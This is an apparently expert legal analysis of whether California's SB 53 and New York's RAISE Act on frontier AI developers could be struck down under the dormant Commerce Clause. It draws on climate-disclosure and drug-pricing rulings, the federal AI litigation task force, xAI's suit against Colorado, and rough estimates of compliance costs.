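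The appeal therefore did not change Wright's Commerce Clause reasoning. His reason for dismissing the claim against SB 253 mostly no longer applies, because the board has since drafted regulations. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the first emissions reports were due on 10 November. A company that objects to reporting emissions from Ohio could now ask a court to decide that claim.

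### What "doing business in California" means

Neither climate law defines "doing business", but section 23101 of California's Revenue and Taxation Code does. Under its general test, a company is doing business in the state if it actively engages in any transaction there for profit. A company also qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it is organised in California or has its commercial headquarters there
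- its sales in California exceed $500,000 or 25% of its total sales, whichever is lower
- its property in California exceeds $50,000 or 25% of its total property, whichever is lower
- its payroll in California exceeds $50,000 or 25% of its total payroll, whichever is lower.

The state adjusts the dollar amounts for inflation, and the sales figure had reached about $735,000 by 2024. In 2025, the Air Resources Board's staff proposed using the tax code's conditions on headquarters and sales for the climate laws, but not its conditions on property and payroll. Morgan Lewis' *California Climate Disclosure Update* (2025) reports that the board was still clarifying key definitions that November, two years after the laws passed.

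In *Swart Enterprises v. Franchise Tax Board* (2017), a California appeals court held that a company with a farm in Kansas was not doing business in California merely because it owned 0.2% of an investment fund there. California uses a narrower test than this general one to decide which outside companies must register with its Secretary of State. The narrower test excludes interstate commerce, so a Texas company that only sells online subscriptions to Californians could be doing business in California for tax purposes without having to register.

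Senator Wiener wrote in 2024 that SB 1047 covered any developer doing business in California, a phrase with several possible meanings. The tax code's sales condition would easily cover an AI developer in Austin with many Californian subscribers. It would also cover a developer that sold only accounting software in California and used its frontier model privately in Texas, because the condition counts sales of any product. But it would not cover a company in Seattle that gave its model away and sold nothing to Californians, no matter how many Californians used the model.

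The last two examples show why a "doing business" clause is an imperfect fit for a safety law: it measures a company's commercial ties to the state, which may have little to do with the danger its models pose there. Gibson Dunn, the law firm representing the business groups, made a related complaint that SB 261 applied even to companies that had never sold products in the state.

### How the climate ruling applies to AI developers

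Wright's order helps California and New York most in defending their publication requirements. An AI developer's safety framework is similar to a climate risk report because in both, a large company must explain on its website how it manages a danger. A developer that complained only about the cost of writing the framework would probably lose for the same reason the Chamber did.

SB 53, however, does not expressly limit its coverage to developers that do business in California. Wright relied on the fact that SB 261 applied equally to all companies doing business in the state, regardless of origin. A developer with no business in California could argue that this reasoning does not apply to it, an argument unavailable to companies covered by the climate laws. California could respond by accepting that SB 53 does not cover that developer. The RAISE Act's territorial clause avoids part of this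 difficulty.

The ruling is harder to apply to SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their frameworks. The groups had alleged that SB 261's purpose was to shame companies into cutting emissions across the country. In rejecting a separate preemption claim, Wright held that even if this was true, the law did not regulate emissions, because a company could comply by disclosing its climate risks and any measures it had taken, without reducing its emissions.

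A large AI developer can't satisfy California's framework rule or New York's similar rule by disclosure alone, so this reasoning does not help either state defend its rule.

Developers could probably challenge most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act without waiting for regulations, because the statutes set out the duties. But if they challenge New York's charge for its regulator's costs before DIGIT, the state's new AI office, decides how to divide those costs, a court might find the challenge premature, as Wright did with SB 253.

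Wright's order is also from a single trial judge, so other judges do not have to follow it. The groups had weakened their Commerce Clause claim by basing most of it on discrimination. A developer that instead presented evidence about a particular duty and particular work outside California would raise questions that he did not have to answer.

### Minnesota's drug price law

In 2023, Minnesota banned manufacturers from imposing excessive price increases on generic and off-patent drugs that reached consumers in the state. The ban did not apply to wholesalers or pharmacies. Most manufacturers sell to Minnesotans only indirectly, through national wholesalers that buy in bulk and resell the drugs to pharmacies.

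In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*, a trade group for generic drug manufacturers sued Minnesota's Attorney General, Keith Ellison. Its lawyers included William Jay (Schiltz, 2023), who later criticised state AI laws in a16z's discussion of the Commerce Clause. Judge Patrick Schiltz granted a preliminary injunction, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed it in June 2025.

Judge Jonathan Kobes wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025). He explained that neither the association's manufacturers nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. The state conceded that it could penalise a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota. Kobes concluded that the law controlled prices outside the state. He read *Ross* as preserving the older rule against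 such control, even where a law does not discriminate. He compared the Minnesota law with the Illinois takeover law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* because both directly regulated transactions wholly outside the state.

The manufacturers all had Minnesota licences, which the state requires from every company in the supply chain, but the licences did not give Minnesota power over the prices the manufacturers charged elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a developer's registration with DIGIT would not justify every New York rule about the developer's work in other states.

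The injunction blocks the law only in part. Minnesota can still enforce the law against manufacturers that are located in the state or ship drugs there directly, according to the O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing*. Most manufacturers fall into neither group, so the law lost much of its practical value. The ruling addressed whether the association was likely to win and did not finally decide the case.

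The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the appeal, but not all courts have agreed with its ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* (2026) describes a similar ruling against Maryland in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Frosh* (2018) and a contrary one in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2025), in which a federal judge refused to block a similar Illinois law. An appeal in the Illinois case was pending at the end of August 2026. Law360's *2nd Circ. Won't Block Connecticut Drug Price Cap* reports that the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in New York, has refused to block Connecticut's cap on generic drug prices while a suit by drug wholesalers continues.

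The Illinois judge thought *Ross* had left the question open. California's pork law regulated sales inside the state based on how farmers elsewhere had raised the pigs, whereas Illinois regulated sales elsewhere because of their effects on Illinois consumers. The judge saw no discrimination in the Illinois law and doubted that *Edgar* was still good authority on the Commerce Clause, since the Supreme Court had suggested in *Ross* that *Edgar* might instead concern the limits of each state's authority over the others.

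The AI laws are closer to the Illinois law in this respect, because they place duties on the developer based on what its model might later do to people in the state. If the Seventh Circuit upholds the Illinois ruling, defenders of the AI laws will have an appellate decision to cite against *Ellison*. Either way, federal courts in California and New York do not have to follow *Ellison*, which is an Eighth Circuit decision.

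### Whether *Ellison* could reach a law that sets no prices

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act regulates what developers charge, so a developer relying on *Ellison* would first have to persuade a court that the rule in that case covers more than prices. Kobes repeatedly described the fault in Minnesota's law as control over prices, but his comparison with *Edgar* gives the developer some support because the Illinois takeover law did not control prices.

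The developer would also have to identify a transaction wholly outside the state and show that the law directly regulates it. Suppose a developer in Seattle licenses a frontier model to a cloud company in Oregon, which then offers it to customers in New York. The model operates in New York, so on a literal reading the RAISE Act applies to the Seattle developer. The developer could compare its licence to the drug sale in New Jersey. New York would need to do more than point to its customers, because Minnesota made much the same argument about its consumers and lost.

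But Minnesota's law controlled the most important term of the sale. The RAISE Act makes the Seattle developer publish safety information and report incidents, without changing what it can license to the Oregon company or on what terms. This difference would probably defeat a claim based on *Ellison*. The claim would have been stronger against the RAISE Act's June 2025 text, which banned some releases. It could also be strong if a state required an out-of-state developer to suspend a model or get approval before licensing it elsewhere.

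Drug companies have tried to extend *Ellison* themselves. Courthouse News reports that Novartis relied on it in an appeal against a Missouri law meant to expand access to discounted drugs, and that its lawyer complained the state had done this "by regulating manufacturers". Law360's *Colo. Exits Pharma Group's Challenge Of Drug Discount Law* reports that a federal court in Colorado rejected a claim that a similar law controlled business outside the state. Even if Novartis won, a ruling about discounted drugs would not directly address safety reports.

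### Laws that do not distinguish between places

In a memo for the American Innovators Network, Arnold & Porter makes a broader argument that does not depend on prices. The firm says a law that regulates conduct regardless of where it occurs "still may be unconstitutional as applied out-of-state", particularly if the conduct has no significant effects in the state that passed the law.

The firm thinks a hypothetical North Dakota law could be vulnerable if it regulated the development of AI applications, wherever it happens, because of the state's interest in safe AI.

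The firm concludes too quickly that a law that doesn't mention place regulates conduct everywhere. Most statutes don't mention place. California's theft law doesn't say that the theft must happen in California, but nobody thinks it applies to a theft in Paris. The memo does not discuss the presumption against extraterritorial application. If a court used it to narrow SB 53, the law might never apply to the conduct that the firm says California cannot regulate.

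A federal court unsure how to read SB 53 could ask the California Supreme Court, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.*, the case about overtime for instructors from other states. The federal court would not need to decide whether the Constitution allowed the state law until it learned what the law meant.

Whether a law mentions a place is also a poor guide to its validity. Minnesota's price law applied only to drugs that reached consumers in Minnesota, but the Eighth Circuit still blocked its use against sales elsewhere. The decision depended on which transaction the state was controlling. In its discussion of *Pike*, the firm similarly warns that a trigger inside the state does not protect a law from challenge.

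The Austin developer has a stronger argument if a court concludes that SB 53 covers conduct outside California, such as the developer's private use of a model in Texas. The developer could then quote *Healy v. Beer Institute*, in which the Supreme Court barred states from regulating commerce wholly outside their borders, even if that commerce affected them. California would reply that the Court in *Ross* read *Healy* as a case about protectionism.

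Even if the developer won, the remedy would probably be as narrow as the injunction in *Ellison*, which let Minnesota keep enforcing its law against manufacturers that dealt directly with the state.

The memo also gives an incomplete account of how courts had ruled by December 2025. It describes *Ellison* as invalidating Minnesota's price regulation, but the Eighth Circuit had only affirmed a preliminary injunction. It omits the contrary Illinois ruling and Wright's order on climate disclosure, both of which came earlier. Omitting Wright's order matters more because safety reports have more in common with climate reports than with drug prices.

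California's Attorney General could avoid many of these disputes by publicly stating that the office will not apply SB 53 to work done wholly outside California on models that Californians cannot use. In the climate case, Wright treated the state's failure to disavow enforcement of SB 261 as evidence that companies faced a real threat of enforcement. Such a statement would make it harder for the Austin developer to sue before California tried to penalise it.

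## The federal campaign against state AI laws and the suit over Colorado's act

In late 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the Commerce Clause argument that they regulate interstate commerce. But when the Department joined its first case, over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, it relied on a different part of the Constitution.

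### The executive order

In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as Andy Jung recounts in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A draft executive order leaked that month proposed a team of government lawyers to bring Commerce Clause and other claims against state AI laws. It also criticised SB 53 as a burdensome disclosure law based on speculation about catastrophic risk.

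Trump signed the final order, which left out the criticism of SB 53, on 11 December. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that state AI laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, that some force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders, impinging on interstate commerce". The order gives no example of a law that regulates beyond a state's borders. The only state law it mentions is Colorado's, which it cites as an example of ideological bias.

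The order told the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The task force could argue that the laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful. This gave the Commerce Clause argument a well-funded advocate but did not make it stronger, because a president cannot strike down a state law by order and the courts still have to apply *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026), an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the strategy depends on an outdated view of the internet.

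Two provisions of the order could affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though it names neither law and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The first gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment "or any other provision of the Constitution". Under the second, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider, once the list was out, a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Both laws consist mostly of disclosure and reporting duties, so such a standard could displace much of them if the FCC has the power to adopt one.

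States on the list could also lose part of their federal broadband funding. The administration could therefore pressure California or New York without persuading a judge that either state had violated the Commerce Clause.

### The task force and the overdue list

The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws was due by 11 March, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes, but Jung found that it was still unpublished on 22 June. As of that date, therefore, the Commerce Department had not officially identified SB 53 or the RAISE Act as onerous, and the FCC's 90-day period for starting work on a disclosure standard had not begun.

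The administration continued to focus on Colorado. In July, a new federal proposal mentioned the state's discrimination law even though Colorado had already repealed it, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

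### xAI's claims against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend them money or treat them for an illness. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from "algorithmic discrimination" and to disclose the risks to their business customers, the public and the state's Attorney General. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

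Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, on 9 April. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six claims, two of which rest on the Commerce Clause.

| Claims | Constitutional ground | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | First Amendment | The act would make xAI change Grok's answers and publish statements on a contested subject |
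| 3 | Commerce Clause (extraterritoriality) | The act regulates decisions and contracts made wholly outside Colorado |
| 4 | Commerce Clause (*Pike* balancing) | The burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the benefit to Colorado |
| 5 | Due process | The act's central terms are too vague |
| 6 | Equal protection | The act exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity |

Colorado's act included the sort of wording that California left out. It applied only to developers "doing business" in Colorado, a condition that Senator Wiener had mistakenly attributed to SB 1047, and it protected only Colorado residents. In its extraterritoriality claim, xAI argued that the act still reached too far because neither the resident nor the decision had to be in Colorado. In its example, a healthcare company with no offices in Colorado licenses Grok and uses it in a medical decision about a Coloradan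 who visits one of its clinics in another state. xAI, a Nevada company with its headquarters in California, could then be liable under Colorado law.

To support this argument, xAI cited *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), in which the Eighth Circuit rejected a Minnesota law on trading precious metals. That law covered sales to Minnesota residents anywhere in the world, so a trader could break it without selling anything in Minnesota.

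The healthcare example is a good one, but it doesn't justify blocking the whole act. A court could exempt decisions about Coloradans in other states and leave the rest of the act in force, or it could read the act as not covering those decisions.

xAI also had a problem with its own connection to Colorado. It relied on a footnote in *Ross* about laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people "with no connection to the State". Yet it also told the court that it did business in Colorado and had many registered users there. It had to, because otherwise the act would not have covered it and it would have had no reason to sue. A developer challenging SB 53 could avoid this contradiction, since that law covers anyone who has trained a frontier model. But a developer with no connection to California would find it harder to show that the state was likely to enforce the law against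 it.

For its *Pike* claim, xAI said that it would have to change Grok nationwide to comply, and might have to retrain it at considerable expense. It contrasted this burden with the act's benefit, which it called "highly speculative" because the legislature had made no findings that AI systems were discriminating and existing laws banned discrimination in jobs, housing and lending. It also quoted Weiser, the defendant, who had called the act "really problematic" in 2025.

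xAI's evidence about the national market was weaker. It quoted the executive order's statements that state regulation creates a patchwork and sometimes reaches across borders, but these are the administration's opinions, and they give a judge no figures to weigh. A more useful authority was *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999), in which the Tenth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Colorado, reasoned that the internet needs a cohesive national scheme of regulation. That decision is 24 years older than *Ross*, however, and does not bind judges in California or New York.

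### The Justice Department's intervention and the pause

On 24 April, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) alleged only a violation of the Equal Protection Clause. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

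Procedure may partly explain the Department's choice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* records that Domenico let the government intervene under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives it an unconditional right to join equal protection cases that the Attorney General certifies as important to the public. The Act gives no such right in cases based only on the Commerce Clause. The Department also had political reasons, since the administration had been campaigning against diversity policies in general.

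Also on 24 April, Weiser agreed with xAI and the Department to pause enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause three days later. Weiser may not investigate or penalise violations that occur before, or within 14 days after, the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for a preliminary injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes the same terms.

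Jung counts this as the task force's first win and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement". xAI did get the protection it needed, but by agreement. Chung approved the pause because it would save the parties money and harm nobody. He expressed no view on whether the act was constitutional.

Colorado then repealed the act on 14 May and replaced it with SB 26-189, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal but was not its only cause. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the act in 2024, and he and Weiser had been asking legislators to revise or delay it.

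The pause also covers the replacement law. xAI must request its injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that the rules were still proposals in late October, when business groups asked Weiser to reconsider them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, last updated on 16 November, shows no request for an injunction and no ruling on any of the six claims. The court has not considered whether Colorado violated the Commerce Clause, and may never do so if xAI drops those claims when it amends its complaint.

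### How Colorado's act compares with the frontier laws

Like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Colorado's original act covered developers based in other states, required them to disclose how they managed risks, and relied mainly on the state's attorney general for enforcement. The three laws differ in other ways that matter under the Commerce Clause.

| | Colorado's original act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
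|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI used in important decisions about people | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same as SB 53 |
| Connection to the state | Developer does business there; decision affects a resident | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating there |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same as SB 53 |
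| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

xAI's best evidence of a burden was that it might have to retrain Grok to satisfy Colorado. Neither frontier law tells developers what their models may say, and a developer can publish the same safety framework everywhere. SB 53 also contains legislative findings about the risks of advanced AI, so a challenger could not repeat xAI's complaint that the legislature had offered no reasons.

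The strength of an extraterritoriality claim also depends on where the developer is based. To show how far Colorado's act extended beyond the state, xAI listed the main companies that sell AI models to businesses (itself, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), all of which have their headquarters in California. Any of them would have a much weaker claim against SB 53, because California would mostly be regulating work done within its borders. Against New York, they would be in roughly the same position as xAI was against Colorado, although they could not complain about a model that they kept out of New York.

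### Whether anyone has challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged either law on Commerce Clause grounds. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on the absence of any reported case, and a recent suit might have attracted little attention.

xAI has been the most active litigant among the developers, but its other known suits concern different laws. In late 2025, it sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, explains. In July 2026, it sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment claims in that case. Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, where xAI could have cited both *Styczinski* and the 2025 ruling against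 the state's drug price law, so its decision not to use the Commerce Clause there is notable.

The largest developers have mostly supported the frontier laws in public. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise existing practices and endorsed it before the legislature passed it. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen it. Both companies welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, but also called for federal legislation. Anthropic has since argued that any federal preemption should be "construed narrowly", according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

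None of this proves why nobody has sued, and the developers do not seem to have said why. A company would probably gain little from attacking a law it had praised, especially one that required few changes to its practices. This explanation fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than xAI, which has already sued its home state over a disclosure law.

The rules on standing probably matter too. A challenger in federal court must show that the law threatens it with a real injury, which xAI did by describing its Colorado customers and its fear of enforcement. Few companies have trained a frontier model, and fewer are large enough to owe the heaviest duties. a16z, the laws' most detailed critic on Commerce Clause grounds, does not train frontier models and would probably need a company covered by one of the laws to sue.

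Jung points out that the Justice Department relied on xAI to start the Colorado case and would face greater difficulties in a suit of its own. If a developer sued over SB 53, the Department could join as it did in Colorado only if the developer had an equal protection claim, and SB 53 has no provision on race, sex or diversity to support one.

A developer that wanted to avoid publishing a safety framework in California would probably start with a free speech argument, because the First Amendment challenge to the state's climate disclosure laws has so far done better than the Commerce Clause challenge.

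A developer may also be too late to get a quick injunction against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In the Minnesota case, the judge refused to block the law before it took effect because xAI had waited nearly three months after it was signed to ask. Developers have been subject to SB 53 since January, and Hochul signed the RAISE amendment in March. A court could still hear an ordinary challenge to either law, but the developer would probably have to comply in the meantime.

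### The preemption bills in Congress

Opponents of state AI laws may also be waiting for Congress, which could preempt those laws without any finding that they violate the Commerce Clause. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", and several members have since proposed national rules.

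The proposal most relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. For three years, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

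The draft would leave states free to regulate the deployment and use of AI. It would probably displace SB 53's rules on how developers test and secure models before release, but the duty to publish a report at deployment might survive. A court would have to decide whether New York's RAISE Act targets the development of models or their deployment and operation, since its territorial clause mentions all three.

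The draft soon met opposition from House Democrats, and in June Jung described Congress as gridlocked. If it passed, developers would have less reason to bring a Commerce Clause case, because it would remove the parts of the state laws that intrude most on their work. They could still challenge what remained. Congress can authorise state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause, but courts require it to do so in unmistakably clear terms. A provision that merely leaves some state laws in place would probably not be enough.

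## Whether the burdens outweigh the benefits, and whether developers can avoid them

A company that challenged SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act under *Pike* would have to show a substantial burden on interstate commerce before a court compared that burden with the law's local benefits. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in California, follows this order strictly. In *National Association of Optometrists & Opticians v. Harris* (2012), it upheld state rules that kept chains of opticians from offering eye examinations in their shops, without examining the rules' benefits, because it had found no significant burden. A challenger therefore needs good evidence of the law's costs, which hardly anyone has published.

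### What compliance might cost

The fiscal estimates in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) cover the state's spending but not developers' costs. The Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year to handle reports, and the Department of Technology hundreds of thousands. The state's Department of Justice might need at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hired staff to bring cases.

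No developer, regulator or independent researcher appears to have published a figure for what either law costs a developer. The business groups that wanted SB 53 amended called its costs significant without estimating them. The largest number in a16z's 2025 post on the Commerce Clause, "possibly in the hundreds of millions of dollars annually", comes from an analysis of a different California bill, AB 1018, and refers to costs for local government agencies.

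If a large frontier developer needed 20 full-time employees to comply with both laws, at $400,000 each, and spent another $2 million on lawyers and outside evaluators, compliance would cost it $10 million a year. These figures are assumptions, and they are probably high for a company that has only just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold.

| Annual revenue | Assumed annual cost | Share of revenue |
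|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
| $2 billion | $10 million | 0.5% |
| $20 billion | $10 million | 0.05% |

The pork producers in *Ross* alleged a 9.2% cost increase. For compliance to take that share of its revenue, a developer at the threshold would have to spend $46 million a year, enough for 110 employees on the same assumptions. The comparison is loose because the pork figure was a share of production costs, not revenue. Many AI companies also lose money, so 2% of revenue may be a heavier burden than it sounds.

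A court should count only the costs that the laws add. Anthropic said that many frontier companies already followed the practices in SB 53. If we also assume that three-quarters of the work would have happened anyway, the extra cost for a developer at the revenue threshold falls to $2.5 million, or 0.5% of revenue. New York's charge to fund its regulator would add a little. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000.

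Even solid figures on compliance costs might not be enough. Judge Wright dismissed the *Pike* claim against California's climate risk law partly because higher compliance costs alone are not a substantial burden on interstate commerce. A developer would do better to show that it had delayed or withdrawn a product for customers in other states.

### Whether small developers bear the cost

According to a16z, the cost of state AI laws falls hardest on "Little Tech", its name for start-ups and open-source developers, which often have no general counsel or policy staff. The firm made this argument before SB 53 passed and directed it mainly at AB 1018 and the June text of the RAISE Act. As enacted, SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties on most start-ups.

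Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations is expensive. If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the training takes 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours, and costs about $83 million. The threshold will become cheaper to reach as the price of computing keeps falling, but a company that can pay for such a run can also afford legal help.

If that company's revenue is $500 million or less, its main regular duty is the basic seven-item report. If the report took one employee two weeks, it would cost about $15,000 at the salary assumed above, or 0.02% of what the company spent on training. The company has a few other duties, such as reporting incidents, but the civil penalties for breaking the reporting and disclosure rules apply only to large frontier developers.

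Some smaller companies could still feel the effects. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a start-up controlled by a large company counts as large. A minority investment from a venture capital firm would not normally make it count as large. Start-ups that buy access to someone else's model might also pay slightly more for it.

a16z supports its argument with a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. But that law placed substantial duties on small companies as well. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act put nearly all the work on large ones, which should give small competitors a slight advantage. California's business groups complained about exactly this.

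### Leaving the market

In *Ross*, four justices thought it mattered that pork producers could comply everywhere, keep a separate supply for California or leave the state. a16z argues that AI developers often cannot leave a state, separate their operations by state or pass their costs on to customers.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can leave a jurisdiction by blocking users there. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023 during a dispute with the country's privacy regulator. Blocking a single state accurately is harder, but companies do it. The social network Bluesky, which had a small staff, blocked users in Mississippi in August 2025 because of the state's age-verification law. Some users get around such blocks, and some people in neighbouring states lose access by mistake.

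Judges used to take these difficulties more seriously. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law on online material harmful to minors, partly because publishers had no way to keep New Yorkers off a website. The Harvard Law Review essay on Trump's executive order argues that the doctrine has since changed.

a16z is right that developers of open-weight models cannot reliably withdraw from a state. Licence terms can partly solve this. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models withheld the right to use them from people and companies based in the European Union, which suggests that developers find such restrictions worthwhile. But a licence does not stop anyone from copying the files, and under a literal reading of New York's territorial clause, it might not release the developer from its duties. California or New York could fix this by treating a genuine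 licence restriction as withdrawal from the state.

The harm from being unable to leave a market depends on what staying requires. Pork producers who stayed in the California market had to pay for more space for their pigs, whereas an open-weight developer who cannot leave New York has to publish documents and report incidents. The June text largely eliminated the worst outcome that a16z described, a nationwide block on a model's release.

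a16z expected courts to answer that open source is only one company's preferred way of doing business, which the Commerce Clause does not protect. It replied that both the Biden and Trump administrations had supported open models, but political support does not give a business model special constitutional protection. A better reply, which a16z also touches on, is that the disappearance of open-weight models would hurt people in every state and so harm the interstate market as a whole. But a law that lets developers release such models as long as they publish a report is unlikely to make the models disappear.

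### Free products and higher prices

As a16z reads *Ross*, the pork producers' claim was weaker because farmers could pass at least some of their costs on to consumers. The firm points out that all the leading AI companies offer free versions of their models, so "there is simply no price to raise". It warns that a New York statute could end free access for every American.

But a large frontier developer has more than $500 million in revenue, so it has paying customers. If all of it came from subscriptions at $20 a month, the company would have about 2.1 million subscribers, and the assumed $10 million would cost each of them 40 cents a month. The company could raise its subscription price or charge its business customers more. Companies offer free versions largely to attract paying customers, and a 2% increase in costs probably would not change that. The firm concedes that a judge might treat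 free access as a "favored method" of business.

If a developer raised its subscription price nationally, people outside California would pay most of the extra 40 cents, because California has about 12% of the country's population. According to a16z, the Court in *Ross* thought out-of-state consumers were unlikely to pay for California's pork rule. California could not make that argument about a national price increase, but it could argue that 40 cents is not a substantial burden.

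The firm also describes nonfinancial burdens. It fears that developers will neglect routine safety problems while they assess catastrophic ones, though this worry is more realistic for a small team than for a company with $500 million in revenue. It adds that forced disclosure can burden speech, and that this burden also affects the interstate market. After the Ninth Circuit's November ruling on climate disclosure, a developer with that complaint would probably bring it directly under the First Amendment.

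### One framework for several states

A company cannot write a safety framework for one state alone. a16z points out that a statement covering only the risks in New York would probably violate the statute. Developers therefore lack the second option in *Ross*, separation, but they need it much less than pork producers did, because they can show New York a framework written for California at almost no extra cost, whereas giving more pigs extra space costs more money.

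The two laws overlap enough to make this practical. The New York State Senate's text lists the same ten framework topics as California's, mostly in the same words.

| Duty | California | New York | Can a developer reuse its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describe its approach to ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten | Yes, if it meets New York's wording |
| Report at deployment | Publish on its website | The same | Yes |
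| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule it chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Yes, but it must file twice |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes, but it must file twice |
| Ownership and contact statement | None | Every two years | No |

A developer can comply with both SB 53 and the RAISE Act despite their differences. For example, one that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's. The Illinois mudguard rule, by contrast, conflicted with a rule in Arkansas and forced companies to choose which state to obey.

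CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that stricter state proposals had mostly failed, while laws close to existing industry practice had passed. It also found that four measures for frontier developers, including a safety framework, appear repeatedly in American and foreign legislation. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A company that already does this work for Europe would struggle to attribute its full cost to California.

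Following a framework can be much more burdensome than writing one. If a developer promises to test every model for a month before release, customers in all 50 states must wait that month. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act dictates how long testing must last, and a developer can revise a promise that proves too burdensome.

Each law also has a provision that could reduce duplicate reporting if the federal government adopts its own rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it breaks that standard, it also violates California law. New York's provision is similar, except that the developer must send the state copies of its reports.

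These provisions do not reduce developers' work until a suitable federal standard exists and the state designates it. They also cover only incident reports, so a developer would still have to produce a framework and a deployment report for each state. Neither law lets a developer meet one state's requirements by filing with the other. Adding that option would remove some of the remaining duplication and weaken any complaint about a patchwork of laws.

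### Whether disclosure makes people safer

In 2025, a16z wrote that the RAISE Act did not contain "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use of AI". This was wrong about the June text, which required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, as the same post notes. The claim is closer to the truth about the amended act and SB 53, because neither sets a minimum standard of safety. A careless developer could publish a weak framework and follow it fully.

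The California Legislature describes a narrower purpose in *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It found that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some were not reporting enough to protect the public, and that the government needed prompt notice of serious incidents. New York's legislature made nearly identical findings.

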